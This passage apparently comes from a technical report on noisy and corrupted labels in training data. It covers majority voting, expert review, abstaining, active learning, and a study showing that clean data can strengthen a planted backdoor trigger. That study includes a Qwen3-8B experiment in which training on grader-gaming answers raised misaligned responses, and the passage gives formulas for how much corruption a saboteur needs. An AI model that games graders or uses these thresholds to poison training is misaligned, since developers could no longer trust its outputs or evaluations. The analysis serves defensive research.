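Oyen and colleagues tested complete training methods on CIFAR-10. CleanLab is software for confident learning, MixUp trains on blends of two images and their labels, and SCE uses a loss that is less sensitive to wrong labels. Each cell of the table gives two accuracies, the first when every image in a class was equally likely to be mislabelled and the second when the chance of mislabelling depended on the image.

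| Method | 40% noise, two wrong classes | 60% noise, two wrong classes | 60% noise, one wrong class |
|---|---|---|---|
| CleanLab | 86.3% / 84.3% | 73.1% / 56.9% | 21.7% / 32.1% |
| MixUp | 86.3% / 78.3% | 64.3% / 53.6% | 12.3% / 41.8% |
| Co-Teaching | 71.3% / 67.8% | 43.3% / 35.1% | 22.8% / 28.8% |
| SCE | 82.7% / 77.7% | 42.9% / 33.7% | 15.5% / 24.0% |

With two possible wrong classes, every method did worse when the flips depended on the image. With one possible wrong class and 60% noise, every method did better with image-dependent flips. In that condition, flips that don't depend on the image make the wrong label the most common one throughout the class, whereas image-dependent flips probably leave some kinds of image with mostly correct labels. On CIFAR-100, the four methods lost 3 to 10 points from image-dependent flips at 40% noise with two wrong classes, but at 20% noise the differences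 were small and went in both directions.

These tables have no results for ordinary training, so they can't show whether the methods helped. In Oyen and colleagues' tests on synthetic data, CleanLab and Co-Teaching both did better than ordinary training at 10% noise. At higher rates, CleanLab made little difference and Co-Teaching did worse than ordinary training.

The benchmark by Islam and colleagues shows a similar change as noise increases. When labels came from images with artificial snow, 19% of them were wrong, and Co-Teaching raised accuracy from 78.9% to 84.3%. When labels came from heavily pixelated images, 58% were wrong, and ordinary training reached 46.5% accuracy, compared with 37.0% for DivideMix and 27.1% for Co-Teaching. Speckled images were often labeled "frog", and only 24% of those given that label were frogs.

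Filters can also work well against heavy instance-dependent noise. In the colon-tissue experiment by Ma and colleagues, with a nominal noise rate of 50%, Co-Teaching raised the best accuracy from 77% to 92%, and DivideMix did about as well. But the flip rates in that experiment did not depend on how hard an image was.

On standard benchmarks, the newest methods handle instance-dependent noise almost as well as uniform noise. *Stop Replacing Noise with Noise* (Fan and Li, 2026) lists one that scores 96.5% on CIFAR-10 with 40% instance-dependent noise and 96.6% with 50% uniform noise. On CIFAR-100, the same method scores 80.4% with 40% artificial instance-dependent noise, but only 66.3% when 40% of the labels are wrong because of human error. Artificial noise may therefore make these methods look more reliable than they would be with real raters, although differences in the training setup could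 explain part of the drop.

Methods that replace suspicious labels with a network's own predictions can also repeat labelling errors, because the network learned from the same labels. Among human-labelled CIFAR-100 images whose recorded labels appeared most trustworthy, Fan and Li found that the network's suggested label matched the recorded one 99.7% of the time but was correct only 74.7% of the time. They propose judging the recorded label and the suggested replacement separately, which raised the accuracy of existing methods by an average of 0.5 to 1.2 points.

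### More raters per case

A simple remedy is to ask several people about each hard case and take the majority answer. The table shows how often that majority would be right if honest raters were independent and 55% accurate, before and after a saboteur replaced 15% of the answers with wrong ones.

| Raters per case | Honest answers | 15% replaced |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55% | 47% |
| 3 | 57% | 45% |
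| 11 | 63% | 41% |
| 101 | 84% | 26% |
| 401 | 98% | 10% |

Having three raters judge each case, a common arrangement, hardly helps. Four hundred raters per case would settle most cases, but 1,000 hard proofs would then need 400,000 judgements. Adding raters makes the wrong verdict more certain if corruption has reversed the majority or if honest raters share a blind spot.

A model that pools similar proofs needs about 400 labels for each kind of proof, and each label can come from a different proof. For training, labeling more proofs is therefore usually better than relabeling the same ones. Repeated labels are more useful for finding contested cases and building a reliable test set.

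Developers can also limit how many labels each rater contributes. If honest raters are right 55% of the time, saboteurs must control more than 9% of the labels on a given kind of case to reverse its majority. If no rater supplies more than 1% of those labels, at least ten raters have to collude. The limit requires at least 100 raters and a way to group similar cases, but nobody has to know the right answers. It doesn't help when a single AI judge produces every label.

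### Expert review and escalation

Experts with plenty of time may be able to settle cases that ordinary raters can't. They will usually learn more from checking the trained model's answers than from checking the labels. In the dataset of 10,000 ratings, corruption lowered the share of right labels on hard proofs from 55% to 47%. Detecting that change at odds of 100 to 1 would take about 340 expert-checked labels. But the same corruption changed the model from being right about all the hard proofs to being wrong about all of them. A random sample of 100 new proofs would contain about ten hard ones, and the model would get them all wrong.

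For ambiguous cases, the same reversal only lowers the model's accuracy from 55% to 45%. Detecting that drop takes about 230 checks, but the reversal also does much less harm. The checks are therefore most efficient where a reversed verdict does the most harm.

This remedy assumes that slow review is accurate and that the sample includes the affected kind of case. Sampling more heavily where raters disagree makes the second assumption more likely to hold. Some of the sample should still be random, because raters with a shared blind spot may agree on the wrong answer. Experts should also give their own verdict before seeing the model's, since participants in the study by Recchia and colleagues became more confident in wrong AI answers after researching them.

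Escalation applies the same idea to a model in use by sending its uncertain cases to people. If 1,000 of 10,000 new proofs are hard and each hard proof takes an expert an hour, escalation will take 1,000 hours of expert time. That time is wasted if the reviewers are no better than the original raters. Escalation also misses errors that the model makes confidently, and reviewers see a harder mix of cases than the one used to measure their accuracy, much like judges in a debate.

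### Soft labels and abstaining

A soft label records the share of votes for each answer instead of just the majority. If votes on a hard proof change from 55% to 49.5% "invalid", a majority label switches from "invalid" to "valid", while a soft label moves by 5.5 points. Soft labels suit ambiguous cases, where the split reflects real uncertainty about the answer. Hard-to-judge cases have a definite answer, so the split reflects the raters' uncertainty, and soft labels understate how wrong a mistaken verdict would be. Estimating the shares takes several votes per case, or a model that pools similar cases.

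Soft labels help most when the model can decline to answer. Suppose it answers only if it gives one answer a probability of at least t. To make it confidently wrong, a saboteur must replace at least

d = 1 − (1 − t)/a

of the labels, where a is the honest accuracy. With a = 55% and no option to abstain, t is effectively 50% and the threshold is 9%. Requiring 60% confidence raises it to 27%.

The drawback of abstaining is that the model stops answering hard questions even when nobody has corrupted the labels. In the example, it would abstain on a tenth of all proofs, including many that the honest majority had judged correctly. These may also be the proofs people most need help with.

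Abstaining works only if the model's confidence follows the label shares. A network that has memorised its training labels can be confident about an example whose labels are almost evenly split. Some noise-resistant training methods cause the same problem. For example, the preference loss described earlier turned a 55% preference into about 95% confidence.

### Labelling the most uncertain cases

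Active learning uses the model to choose which cases people should label next. A popular rule is to pick the cases where the model's predictions are least certain, because labels on cases it already handles well add little. When the labels are accurate, this can greatly reduce the number needed. In the earlier example of 1,000 proofs ranked by their worst gap, repeatedly labeling the proof in the middle of the remaining range can find the cutoff between valid and invalid proofs with about ten labels.

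A single wrong label can cause a large error in this search. Suppose the true cutoff is 600 and a rater wrongly calls proof 500 invalid. The learner then searches only among proofs 1 to 499, where every correct label is "valid", and settles on a cutoff of 499. It misjudges 101 proofs, about 10%, and never requests another label in the range it got wrong. If the learner had labels for all 1,000 proofs, one wrong label could move the best-fitting cutoff by at most two places.

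The learner can repeat each question, but near the cutoff it needs many answers. If each answer is 55% accurate, the learner needs about 400 to be 98% sure of one step, so ten such steps would take 4,000. The earlier bound for Massart noise includes the same factor of 400 when the noise rate is 45%, and Tsybakov noise is harder still.

Choosing uncertain cases to label also raises the share of labels that are wrong. If developers buy 1,000 new labels at random for the earlier dataset, about 900 go to easy proofs and 100 to hard ones, and 9% of the new labels are wrong. If they buy labels only for the most uncertain proofs, nearly all go to hard ones, and 45% are wrong. A filter designed for a few scattered errors will work poorly on such data. A fixed number of corrupted labels will also do more harm if they are all on hard cases, unless enough uncorrupted labels are added with them.

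Extra labels on hard cases make the majority answer more reliable if most honest answers are right, but they reinforce the wrong answer if a shared blind spot or a saboteur has made most answers wrong. An active learner is safer if it rules out a possible cutoff only after many labels contradict it, and if it spends part of its budget on random cases so that it can discover confident mistakes. Both precautions reduce the label savings that make active learning attractive.

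### When clean data strengthens the poison

Adding good labels to dilute corrupted ones can make the damage worse. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a small digit classifier on 500 images of the digits 0 to 4 that had a white patch in one corner and the wrong label "7", along with correctly labelled images of 5, 6, 8 and 9. The network learned to call a patched 0 to 4 a 7, but it made this mistake on only 9.8% of patched images of the other digits. Adding 9,000 correctly labelled images of 0 to 4 without the patch raised that figure to 60.5%. Adding the same number of correctly labelled 5s, 6s, 8s and 9s instead lowered it to 6.2%.

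The likely reason is that the poisoned images alone don't show whether the digit or the patch accounts for the label "7". The clean images show that the same digits keep their usual labels without the patch, so the network learns to associate the patch with "7" and applies this rule to digits that never carried the patch in training.

The same thing happened with a language model, Qwen3-8B. The poisoned examples were answers that gamed a stated grading criterion, each paired with an instruction to pass the grading script. When the model was trained on these alone, 6.7% of its responses under that instruction were misaligned, compared with 4.3% before training. The rate was 15.7% when it was trained on a dataset of the same size in which 80% of the examples were clean answers to similar tasks, and 6.0% when the clean examples were mathematics problems instead.

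Clarke and colleagues offer a simple regression model of the effect. The strength of the hidden behaviour is

L = 1 / (1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q·n_c)),

where n_p and n_c are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples, and q measures how closely the clean tasks match the poisoned ones. The constants a and c describe how strongly training resists blaming the task or the trigger, which is the feature that marks the poisoned examples. With the team's illustrative constants, a = 50 and c = 1,500, and 5,000 poisoned examples, L is 3% without clean data and 76% with 100,000 closely matching clean examples. If the clean data are unrelated (q = 0), it stays at 3%.

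The experiments used a deliberate trigger rather than corrupted borderline cases, so they don't show that the same thing happens with hard proofs. But the features that make a proof hard could act as a trigger. If a saboteur mislabels proofs that contain a hidden division by zero, and the developer adds correct labels for similar proofs that don't, the model may learn more precisely when to give the wrong verdict.

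Correct labels on the hard proofs themselves are safer. The running example has 532 wrong labels and 468 right ones, so about 65 correct expert labels would restore the right majority. Ordinary raters with 55% accuracy would need to add about 650 labels to do the same.
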